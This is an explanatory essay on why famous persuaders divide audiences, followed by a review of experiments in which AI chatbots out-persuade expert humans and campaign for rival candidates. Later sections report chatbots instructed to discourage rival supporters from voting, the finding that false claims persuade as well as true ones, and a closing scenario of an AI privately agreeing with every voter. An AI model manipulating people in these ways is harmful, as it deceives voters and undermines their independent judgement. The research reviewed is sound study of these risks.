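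The table uses invented figures to show what this could mean for one speech. "Sympathetic" listeners have values that fit the speech, and "unsympathetic" listeners have values that conflict with it. Acceptance is the share of listeners who accept the speech among those who receive it.

| Attention to politics | Receive it | Sympathetic: accept | Sympathetic: change | Unsympathetic: accept | Unsympathetic: change |
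|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% | 7% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 90% | 81% | 10% | 9% |

The speech divides the most attentive people far more than the least attentive. It also converts more unsympathetic listeners in the middle row than in the other two, because these people hear a fair amount of it but don't always recognise which side it comes from. A speaker who judged his success by the opponents who argue with him would miss most of these converts.

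In Zaller's model, someone who rejects a message keeps her opinion, so a single speech can't cause backlash. Coppock nevertheless counts the model among the theories that predict backlash, and thinks the prediction is wrong. The two readings are compatible if a speech provokes a reply, because attentive opponents may reject the speech, accept the reply and end up further from the speaker's position than they began.

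Plenty of evidence shows that informed people's opinions line up with their party's. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, looked at the best-informed quarter of American registered voters in a 2008 survey. Of those who did not support higher taxes on the rich, 73% wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who supported higher taxes. No obvious logic connects the two issues, so Zaller suspects that many people take both opinions from leaders they trust. He admits that a survey taken at one point in time can't rule out other causes.

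A more direct test gave the model little support. Canada's parties fought the 1988 election over a free trade agreement with the United States, and interviewers spoke to 3,609 voters during the campaign. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used these interviews to examine each filter separately. As Zaller would expect, 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew, awareness did not strengthen the link between their values and their opinion of the agreement. Voters inclined against the agreement turned away from it sharply during the campaign, the least aware at least as much as the most aware.

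Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in an intense campaign, anyone who receives the parties' messages can tell which message fits their values. If so, people still filter what they hear, but need little political knowledge to do so. *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (Enns, 2007) departs further from Zaller by proposing that opinion changes uniformly across groups, and tests this on attitudes to the Vietnam War and defence spending.

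Zaller now thinks he overstated the power of leaders. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. He also thinks leaders often follow opinions they expect the public to have. In 1963 President Kennedy believed voters would remove him from office if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls did not show such strong feeling. So when supporters agree with a leader, he may have correctly guessed what they would want rather than persuaded them.

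Zaller's filters describe who resists persuasion, but not why people find it unpleasant to agree with an opponent. Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so agreeing with a rival leader can feel disloyal. On this view, reminding people of the conflict should polarise them even without an argument. Obama's and Trump's Thanksgiving turkey speeches had no such effect on views about immigration, though their jokes were only a weak reminder of political conflict.

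People may also resist because they feel pushed. Jack Brehm, another psychologist, called this reactance in 1966. When people think someone is taking away their freedom to choose, they want to reassert it. Reactance should make people resist pressure whoever applies it, which would fit the Kazakh parents who turned away from a president, a cleric and a doctor alike. But in Baxter-King and colleagues' experiment, imagined proof-of-vaccination rules, a much heavier form of pressure than an endorsement, did not generally put people off, so reactance probably matters in some places and not in others.

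### Taking sides

A speaker can also make opponents just by saying what he wants. Suppose 55% of a city's residents want a new motorway and 45% don't. The mayor has kept quiet about it, and half of each group approves of her. She then backs the road. Nobody changes their mind about it, but her approval rises by 20 points among people who want it and falls by 20 among people who don't. Her overall approval is now 52%, almost the same as before, but she has become a divisive figure, with 70% approval in one group and 30% in the other.

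If persuaders acquire opponents this way, the opponents should be people who already disagreed on the issue, including members of the speaker's own party. A dull speaker who took the same position should acquire about as many opponents. The explanation therefore fits Martin Luther King's low ratings in 1966 and Tesla's lost customers, however well King or Elon Musk spoke.

Daniel Hopkins followed the same voters over several years to see whether Trump had this effect in 2016. In *The Activation of Prejudice and Presidential Voting*, he reports that Trump's candidacy activated white voters' prejudice against Black people, meaning that an attitude they already held began to influence their choice of candidate. Other Republican candidates had no such effect. Trump seems to have sorted voters by views they held before he ran, just as the mayor did. But his candidacy did not activate prejudice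 against Latinos. This is surprising because Trump promised a wall on the Mexican border, so that prejudice should have mattered most if voters were responding only to his stated positions.

Taking sides also wins a speaker fewer new supporters over time, because the people who agree with him soon join his side. Hopkins made this point about Trump's appeals on race in the 2020 campaign. Penn Today quotes him as saying that Trump had far more room to gain among less prejudiced white Americans.

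A speaker's opponents may still move towards part of what he wants. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for Trump's border wall. On scales up to 100, her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1, her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, and her liking for her uncle falls from 90 to 8. A poll about the uncle would miss the small rise in support for border security. The numbers are made up, but experiments do find that people can be persuaded by arguments they resent.

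The words a speaker chooses may affect how far each side spreads his message. William Brady and colleagues (2017) studied about 560,000 Twitter messages on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that expressed both emotion and moral judgement was associated with about 20% more shares. People mostly shared these messages with others of the same political leaning, so a speaker who used such language could become famous on his own side while the other side saw little of his case.

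Later tests make the finding less certain. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) found that it did not hold consistently in other sets of tweets. They also showed that a deliberately meaningless measure, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a message, could seem to predict sharing in the same way. Brady and other researchers have since pooled many more data sets and still find a link between moral emotion and sharing, though a smaller one. None of these studies measures persuasion, and users who share an angry message usually agreed with it already.

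### Rivals and the thermostat

Leaders in free countries are rarely the only people trying to persuade their audience. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) argues that citizens hear two opposing streams of messages, and that their opinions depend on how intense each stream is at the time. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s, when most leading politicians in both parties backed the war, Americans who followed politics closely were more likely to support it, including those inclined towards peace. By 1970 the war had prominent critics, and attentive people who leaned towards peace had turned against it.

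If this explanation is right, opposition should grow when rivals speak out and shrink when they stop. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Democratic leaders largely stopped criticising George W. Bush, his approval among Democrats rose from 30% to 81%, according to figures Coppock cites. Neither Bush's skill nor Democrats' party loyalty can have changed that much in a few days, but the rally effect of the attacks could also explain the jump. Roosevelt's case is slightly stronger evidence, because richer voters moved towards him over several years as Republican leaders softened their criticism.

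Opponents can also protest and sue. *Immigration, Race & Political Polarization* describes how they did both after Trump's immigration orders in early 2017. Disapproval of Trump rose from 41% to 51% in his first month in office. Some people may have reacted to the protests, but others surely reacted to the orders.

Rivals' replies can't explain every failure to persuade, since the campaigns in Kalla and Broockman's experiments failed even though their rivals didn't know which voters to reply to. Voters had made up their minds before the canvassers arrived, perhaps because of what rivals had said over many years.

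A government may lose support for its policies even if nobody answers it. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, compared the public in 1995 to a thermostat, which turns the heating up when a room is too cold and down when it is too warm. In his model, people's answers to questions about spending depend on the difference between what they want and what they have:

relative preference = preferred level − actual level

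A voter who wants spending of 100 when it stands at 90 will tell a pollster that she wants more. If a new government raises it to 110, she will say that she wants less, although she still wants 100. Support for more defence spending may have fallen under Reagan for this reason.

In the thermostat explanation, the public reacts to what governments do, so a president who only talks about a policy should not provoke a reaction. It therefore can't explain why the public turned against George W. Bush's private Social Security accounts or Clinton's health plan, since neither was enacted. People turned against both because of what they heard about them or because of who was proposing them. The growing popularity of the Affordable Care Act under Trump fits the explanation better, since he was actually trying to repeal it.

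Hopkins and Samantha Washington tested whether Trump's rhetoric about ethnic and racial minorities had made white Americans more prejudiced, using a panel of people interviewed 13 times between 2008 and 2018. Expressed prejudice against Black and Hispanic people fell on most measures after the 2016 campaign and election, according to the abstract reproduced in *With the rise of Trump, the fall of racial prejudice?* (Bownds, 2019). Hopkins and Washington say this fits a thermostatic response better than the idea that Trump made prejudice seem normal, in a passage that appears in The Western Journal's *Massive Study Shows Sharp Prejudice Decline Since Trump Was Elected*.

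The fall in white prejudice under Trump does not quite fit the thermostat that Wlezien described, because no government sets the level of prejudice. Penn Today's *Despite Trump’s racial rhetoric, white prejudice has gone down, Penn study finds* reports that the decline was strongest among Democrats, which could equally mean that they were distancing themselves from a man they disliked. There is also no control group, because everyone in the panel lived through Trump's presidency. People may have changed what they were willing to tell an interviewer more than what they felt.

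An average decline in prejudice could also hide a few people who became more hostile. Hopkins told The Washington Post, in a remark that Penn Today repeats, that Trump might have galvanised a small number of highly prejudiced white people while pushing millions more to affirm that they were less prejudiced. In *Trickle-down racism*, Jardina and Piston (2023) examine Trump's effect on white people's dehumanising attitudes, which are more extreme and need not follow the same trend as ordinary survey measures of prejudice. A small galvanised group could do serious harm even if the country became more tolerant overall.

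### How persuaders become famous

All of these explanations start from the fact that famous persuaders have many opponents. But famous persuaders are not a random sample of people who are good at persuading, and may not include most of them.

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide to the World Health Assembly. The assembly adopted the goal the following year, at the height of the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Few acts of persuasion have done more good, yet hardly anyone outside public health has heard of Zhdanov, and he does not appear in arguments about whether great persuaders polarise.

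Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally skilled persuaders, 200 work in bitter public conflicts and 800 work in roles such as negotiator, mediator or organiser, where the parties have a good chance of agreeing. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second become famous, there will be 20 famous persuaders from the first group and 8 from the second. Those who work in conflicts would then make up 71% of the famous persuaders but only 20% of all persuaders. Anyone who studied only the famous ones would conclude that skill and division go together, even though all 1,000 are equally skilled.

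The assumption that conflict brings fame is reasonable. An election or a strike gives journalists something to report for months, while a mediator who quietly settles a dispute ends the story. She may need to stay out of the news so that each side can present the agreement as its own idea.

To test this properly, researchers would have to choose persuaders before anyone knew who would become famous, and then compare their ability with the number of opponents they acquired. That would be hard to do with politicians. The nearest substitute is to study persuasion without regard to the speaker's fame, as Coppock and colleagues did with political advertisements. Their results suggest that persuasion can work without dividing people, though they don't show what a great persuader would do.

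Successful persuasion in private may also be very different from a famous speech. Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 discussions on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and give credit to any reply that changes it. They used a language model to label the tactics in each reply. Conceding a point was the strongest positive predictor of a changed mind, followed by showing empathy. Challenging the other person's assumptions and changing the subject were both associated with failure, while emotional appeals made no clear difference.

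In one discussion, a user argued that a well-paid, unpleasant job was better than a badly paid, enjoyable one. A reply that began with an attack on his reasoning didn't persuade him. He changed his mind when someone began by agreeing that more money does make people happier up to a point, then argued that it matters less once they are comfortable. A crowd probably wouldn't cheer for such a careful concession, and a politician who made one at a rally might seem weak to his own supporters.

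These results come from an unusual audience of people who had asked strangers to change their minds. The labels contain errors, and polite people may win more arguments for reasons unrelated to concession. Freeborn and colleagues also acknowledge that topic and length could explain some of the pattern.

Selection can't be the whole explanation either. Nayib Bukele and Narendra Modi are both famous and widely liked, so fame doesn't always require a divided public. Selection also affects only which persuaders people think of, so it can't cause the reactions that researchers have measured in experiments. The voters in Nicholson's experiment turned against a housing policy because of what they thought of the politician who supported it.

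### What a more skilful speaker could change

Skill would make the most difference to trust. Listeners form their own beliefs about a speaker, but he can change them by conceding a point, taking a position against his own interests or letting someone else make the case. Most of this takes time, and a well-known politician can't easily escape his record.

Loyalty is more clearly a property of the audience. If people reject a message because it comes from the other side, the same speaker will not gain much by improving it. A speaker they don't associate with either side might do better with the same words.

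Three of the explanations (taking sides, rivals' replies and the thermostat) depend mainly on the situation. A speaker can avoid some opponents by being vague or choosing a question on which people already agree, but not if he wants a clear decision on a contested question. His rivals decide whether to answer him, and events can silence them for a while. Eloquence alone cannot stop voters from wanting less of something once the government has given them more than they wanted.

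None of the five explanations requires a limit on how skilled a persuader can be. Selection is about how people compile lists of great persuaders, and doesn't limit anyone's power to persuade. Trust and loyalty would limit how far an audience can be persuaded, though a speaker whom both sides trusted could overcome much of that limit.

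## What experiments with AI persuaders show across different audiences

Trust and loyalty limit how much famous politicians can persuade people, partly because listeners already know which side a politician is on. Chatbots have less of a reputation, so experiments with them give some idea of how persuasive arguments can be without a famous speaker. In these experiments, AI has persuaded people better than skilled humans did, and it has usually moved opponents of a view more than supporters. But the effects shrink greatly within months, and most of the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to have the conversations.

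### AI against expert humans

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. The first three measured opinions. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for around 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

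The setup helped the human persuaders. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten proposals that everyone argued about. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | Random online survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
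| Tournament winners | 87 | The best of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | Returning elite debaters, after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Instructions to persuade with information | about 13 |

In the first two experiments, AI's average effect was 13.9 points, while the highest estimate for any individual human, a coached debater, was 9.9. Most persuaders had fewer than 30 conversations, so the researchers used a method that pulls unusual individual results towards the average for that kind of persuader. This guards against mistaking luck for talent, but it could also underestimate an exceptional persuader. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above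 AI's average, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance could produce.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of beating AI. Someone with Reagan's gifts is presumably much rarer than that, so the experiments can't show that AI would beat the greatest persuaders in history. They do show that champion debaters had not reached the limit of persuasive skill, at least in text conversations, because AI was more persuasive with the same kind of audience.

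The human persuaders could only use text, which suits some people better than others. They couldn't use their voices, faces or an existing relationship, and the software slowed them down by stopping them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. No politicians, salespeople or negotiators were tested as groups.

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and AI raised about 21 pence more. AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its lead came from larger gifts. The stakes were low, and someone who gives 50 pence of a bonus might not set up a monthly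 payment.

### Speed, claims and accuracy

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information in the time available. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and AI from both sides. They built the debaters a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what AI would have written at any point. After using it, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

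Slowing the AI down worked much better. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants learned less from the slower AI and thought its arguments were weaker. They also felt somewhat less understood, but that rating fell about half as much as the other two.

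Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims went with about the same gain in persuasion. Going from 20 claims to 40 would add about as much as going from 5 to 10. If that pattern holds, an AI will gain less and less from talking faster.

However, the number of claims was not assigned at random, and slowing the AI changed its speed, length and content all at once. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain why the coached debaters did as well as an AI that made 12 claims per conversation, since they made only about five, judging from the size of their improvement. They may have chosen their claims better, or gained something from being human that the count doesn't measure. Stories and sympathetic listening don't seem to explain their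 success. The human persuaders said they relied on such methods more than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a similar problem in a 2025 *Science* study of nearly 77,000 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The models that gave the most information were the most convincing, but they also made the most errors. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 50% more effective, while each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points.

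So listeners' ability to spot falsehoods did little to limit persuasion in these conversations. People had no particular reason to check what they heard, and nobody was there to contradict it. In an election, a rival campaign would have a reason to expose a chatbot's mistakes and the resources to do it.

### Opponents and supporters

An average of 13 points could hide large gains among sympathetic people and losses among hostile ones. To check this, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 subgroups. AI had a statistically significant advantage over the human persuaders in 45 of them.

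This result is easy to misread, because an advantage is the difference between two effects:

advantage = effect of AI − effect of human persuaders

AI's advantage over humans would be 6 points if AI moved a group up by 10 points and humans moved it up by 4, but also if AI had no effect and humans moved the group 6 points the wrong way. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by comparing each result with control participants from the same subgroup.

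AI probably did persuade most of these subgroups. It could have outperformed humans in a subgroup without persuading it only if the humans caused a backlash there. But every kind of human persuader raised average agreement by at least 4.7 points, and the experiments on human audiences rarely find a backlash. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That difference is large, even though some of these people may have started close to the middle of the scale, where a small change is enough to turn an opponent into a supporter.

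AI's advantage over humans was also larger among less favourable participants. It was nearly 9 points for someone less favourable than three quarters of the participants, and under 4 points for someone more favourable than three quarters. The *Science* study measured the effect on opponents more directly. According to Vargiu and Nai, the most persuasive AI it tested could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

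A message that moves opponents further than supporters narrows the gap between them, which is the opposite of polarising them. Opponents may move further because they have more room to, not necessarily because they are more open-minded. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points, while someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5.

An experiment on a real ballot measure largely avoids the problem of limited room. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested attitudes to a 2024 proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. People with strong opinions either talked to a chatbot that argued against their view or went into a control group. Strong opponents of legalisation became 14.8 points more favourable than the control group, and strong supporters became 5.6 points less favourable. The test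 included only 99 strong opponents, so their true shift could have been anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

A persuader can also use AI to bring two sides together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments on representative American samples. In the first, conversations with a chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. The second covered immigration. The chatbot worked equally well on liberals and conservatives, but no better than human persuaders or a fixed text, so the result may not have depended on AI.

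### Chatbots for rival candidates

Policy proposals divide people less than party leaders do, so Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in three national elections. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that supported one of two rivals, and measured the participant's preference between the two on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The table shows how much further apart people ended up after talking to the rival chatbots. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence.

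| Election | Participants | Gap with ordinary instructions | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 (Harris and Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney and Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski and Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The ten-point gap in Canada and Poland adds together two movements in opposite directions, since each chatbot moved its listeners by about five points on average. The five-point average includes the candidate's own supporters, who had little room to become more favourable. The candidate's opponents moved further, by up to 10 points according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In both countries, the gap was about the same size among supporters of either candidate, so neither camp was clearly harder to persuade.

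American voters moved less. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that candidates' existing supporters became only slightly more favourable towards them.

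In their replies to the journal's referees, published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, about Harris, so a few more facts could change little. In the experiments on campaign messages about Biden and Trump, voters also responded more to information about the candidate they knew less well. If this is right, a persuasive chatbot will have less effect on opinions about the most famous figures and the oldest arguments. But party loyalty may also be stronger in the United States, and a comparison of three countries can't separate the two explanations.

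The chatbots changed people's preferences between candidates but barely affected their feelings towards the parties. On scales of 0 to 100, Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who had talked to the pro-Trump one differed by less than half a point in their feelings towards either Democrats or Republicans.

None of these three experiments had a control group that talked about something else. This doesn't affect the gaps in the table, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, but it matters more for claims about movement in one direction, including the one apparent case of backlash. When the Polish chatbot arguing for Nawrocki avoided facts, his supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot caused this shift.

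Strong Nawrocki supporters may have become slightly less supportive because of regression to the mean, in which people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a slightly milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why people who had been certain to vote became slightly less certain. Their statistical results for Poland also imply that, when the chatbots avoided facts, Nawrocki's supporters still ended about two points closer to him after talking to his chatbot than after talking to his rival's. If his chatbot had driven them away, they would probably have ended further from him than that. A vague and badly argued appeal might well put people off, but this experiment is weak evidence of it.

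In Canada, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, and in Poland older people changed theirs less. Lin and colleagues found these patterns by searching through many characteristics after the experiment, so other researchers would need to confirm them. The effect of trust is plausible, because participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them.

### Tailored messages and partisan voices

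*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that tailoring arguments to each person depends on people responding differently to the same message, which some researchers dispute. If persuasion is mostly parallel, with different people moving in the same direction by similar amounts, AI would gain little by telling each person what he or she wants to hear, which is how many people expect it to persuade a divided public.

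Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, reports that GPT-4 could be more persuasive than a human in an online debate when it had basic personal information about its opponent.

Most of the other evidence suggests that tailoring adds little. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. In the *Science* study, personalisation made less difference than training a model to persuade or giving it better instructions. When Lin and colleagues stopped the Polish chatbots from personalising their arguments, the gap between the two groups of listeners fell from 9.9 points to 8.4. That change could easily be due to chance, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a real drop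 of several points.

Personalisation means different things in these studies. A chatbot can choose its arguments based on someone's age, sex and politics, or it can answer the objection that person has just raised. Lin and colleagues found that American participants changed their views more when the chatbot responded to their own arguments, but they did not vary this at random, so people who were already willing to change their minds may have given the chatbot more to respond to.

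Another way to tailor a message is to make it sound as if it comes from the reader's own side. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote messages in the language of Democrats or Republicans without naming either party. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants and the claim that American elections are rigged. Nearly 5,000 Democrats and Republicans took part.

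Overall, messages in the style of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than messages in the other party's style. The two clear exceptions were messages saying elections were rigged, where matching the reader's party added about 4 points, and messages against vaccine mandates, where it added a similar amount. Both positions are associated with the political right, but matching made no clear difference to messages for deportation, another position associated with the right.

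Readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating in only 46% of cases, so the experiment is a weak test of how people would respond if they believed a fellow Republican or Democrat had written to them. Its results are compatible with the strong effects of putting Trump's name on a policy, since everyone can tell which side is speaking from his name but often can't from a style of writing. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might imitate partisans more convincingly.

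Even so, GPT-4 writing in its ordinary style beat professional political consultants by 2 to 3 points on average. In a further analysis, messages in a partisan style were highly effective at persuading Democrats on issues where they would normally disagree. Like the conversations about British policies, this suggests that AI does not need to pose as an ally to persuade people who initially disagree.

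### From opinion to action

A change of opinion matters less to a campaign if people don't act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and pressed the button.

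Talking to a chatbot raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic. Participants also became more likely to direct money to the organisation behind the petition. These are large effects for a conversation of about seven minutes. However, signing was easy, and the researchers showed the petition to people who were already taking a paid survey.

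The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match) was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of a petition, but it was the least effective way to get them to sign, adding 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and help planning when and how to act, added 23.7.

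With only 15 and 8 cases to compare, both correlations are imprecise, and a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so any pattern among them would be harder to detect. A chatbot's ability to change opinions is clearly a poor guide to how many people it will get to act, but these results are too limited to conclude that opinions and actions are unrelated.

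Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. One campaign could therefore bring the two sides' opinions closer together while widening the gap in how many of them sign, so the public could look less divided in a poll but more divided in a count of signatures.

In Lin and colleagues' study of the American election, chatbots raised how likely their own candidate's supporters said they were to vote by about 2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The chatbots were also told to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but those supporters' stated likelihood of voting did not clearly change. Almost all of these people were already very likely to vote, which left little room for an increase, and nobody checked whether they voted.

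AI can therefore help a politician the way a rally does, by getting people who already agree to act. The experiments on policies suggest it can also win over some opponents, though perhaps not with the same messages.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors invited participants in the contest with expert humans to answer the same questions again. Among the 2,782 who answered again about the policy proposals, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 to divide, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the amount donated.

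The remaining 1.9 points suggest that participants hadn't moved only to please the researchers, because that kind of effect should have disappeared once the conversation was over. AI also kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the slower humans did, even though information that people absorb very quickly might be easier to forget.

Other studies found that more of the effect lasted over shorter periods. About a third of the effect on American voters' preferences remained after roughly 40 days, and News Central TV reports that about half of an effect measured in Britain remained after a month. These figures are consistent with a loss of six sevenths over most of a year, and they resemble the fading that Coppock found after articles and advertisements. AI has a larger initial effect than those messages, but there is little sign that it keeps people from drifting back to their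 earlier views.

A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, so that most of the effect would last until people voted. It could also repeat them, and many small effects could build up into a large one if each conversation added to what remained of the last. But people who heard the same arguments again might not move any further. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future experiments, and they consider it important because many people already talk to AI regularly.

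## Does the limit on human persuaders carry over to AI?

Experiments with AI mostly measure the effect of one short conversation, which leaves open how much of a whole country an AI could win over. People who doubt that it could win nearly everyone often reason from famous human persuaders. Their argument has three premises:

1. The best human persuaders have won over only part of a public.
2. They fell short because of their audiences and situations, not because they lacked skill.
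3. An AI would face the same audiences and situations.

If all three premises are true, an AI would also win over only part of a public. But that part could be 45% or 95%, and the argument doesn't determine which. The argument also requires that lack of skill played no part in the best human speakers' failure to persuade everyone. If it played even a small part, a more skilful AI could win over more people than they did.

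The first premise is true of most famous politicians. Nayib Bukele was an exception, and so was George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither man owed his popularity mainly to his speeches, which supports the claim that situations matter more than skill. But the exceptions also show how quickly an audience's resistance can change. Many Americans who approved of Bush after the attacks had disapproved of him earlier that month. An AI could benefit from a crisis, or from good results, as much as a politician could.

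### Is there a low ceiling on persuasive skill?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, has argued that persuasion probably has a low skill ceiling, so that even a superintelligent AI might not be much better at it than a talented person. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling because two sensible players always draw, whereas in chess a tiny group of players beats everyone else. He thinks high ceilings are rare and occur mostly where the rules are clear, success is easy to measure and luck plays little part. Persuasion has none of these features, and people also resist when they sense that someone is trying to persuade them.

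His evidence comes partly from political careers. Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in one country, which suggests that they were the right person at the right time more than that they had a talent that works anywhere. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level, their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

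The argument from careers is weaker than it looks because a politician gets few chances to start again, and almost none in another country, whereas a chess player can play thousands of games. On this test, a great political talent who won power once and kept it would look the same as someone who got lucky.

One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel accepts his view of mass persuasion but not of individual persuasion. A speaker with one message for millions of people can use only a few broad facts about them, so extra skill soon stops helping. A persuader who talks to one person can use everything that person has written online and exploit conflicts among their wishes. Suppose a voter wants lower taxes, better hospitals and a smaller public debt. A skilful persuader could lead her to support different policies by choosing which wish to remind her of, and each policy would fit something she already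 wanted.

Others in the discussion pointed out that charisma plainly varies, citing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Lyndon Johnson, a US president known for winning over senators one at a time. Johnson fits the distinction between mass and individual persuasion, since few people remember him as a great public speaker.

In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for chance, persuaders of the same kind differed from one another with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If ability follows a normal distribution, a debater better than 999 in 1,000 fellow elite debaters would have an effect about 2.2 points above their average of 8.3, or roughly 10.5 points. AI's effect was about 13 points, so the small differences among elite debaters are no guide to how persuasive AI can be.

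AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to human speed and message length, so Gietelink Oldenziel may be right that a more eloquent speaker has little left to gain, at least in text. But a persuader can also gain by knowing more and answering faster, and we can't learn from human persuaders where those gains end, because no human could type that fast. The second premise is therefore too strong, since human persuaders were short of something that AI has, whether or not one calls it skill. The audience still mattered a great deal. About half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to AI.

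### The politician who agrees with everyone

The third premise is that an AI would face the same situation as a politician, but an AI does not have to address everyone at once. Another contributor to the debate about skill ceilings imagined a politician who spends 15 minutes alone with each voter, expressing opinions the voter already holds. The politician later publishes a vague statement, and each voter interprets it in light of their private talk. Talking to a million voters this way would take a human more than 28 years without sleep, but an AI could do it in an afternoon.

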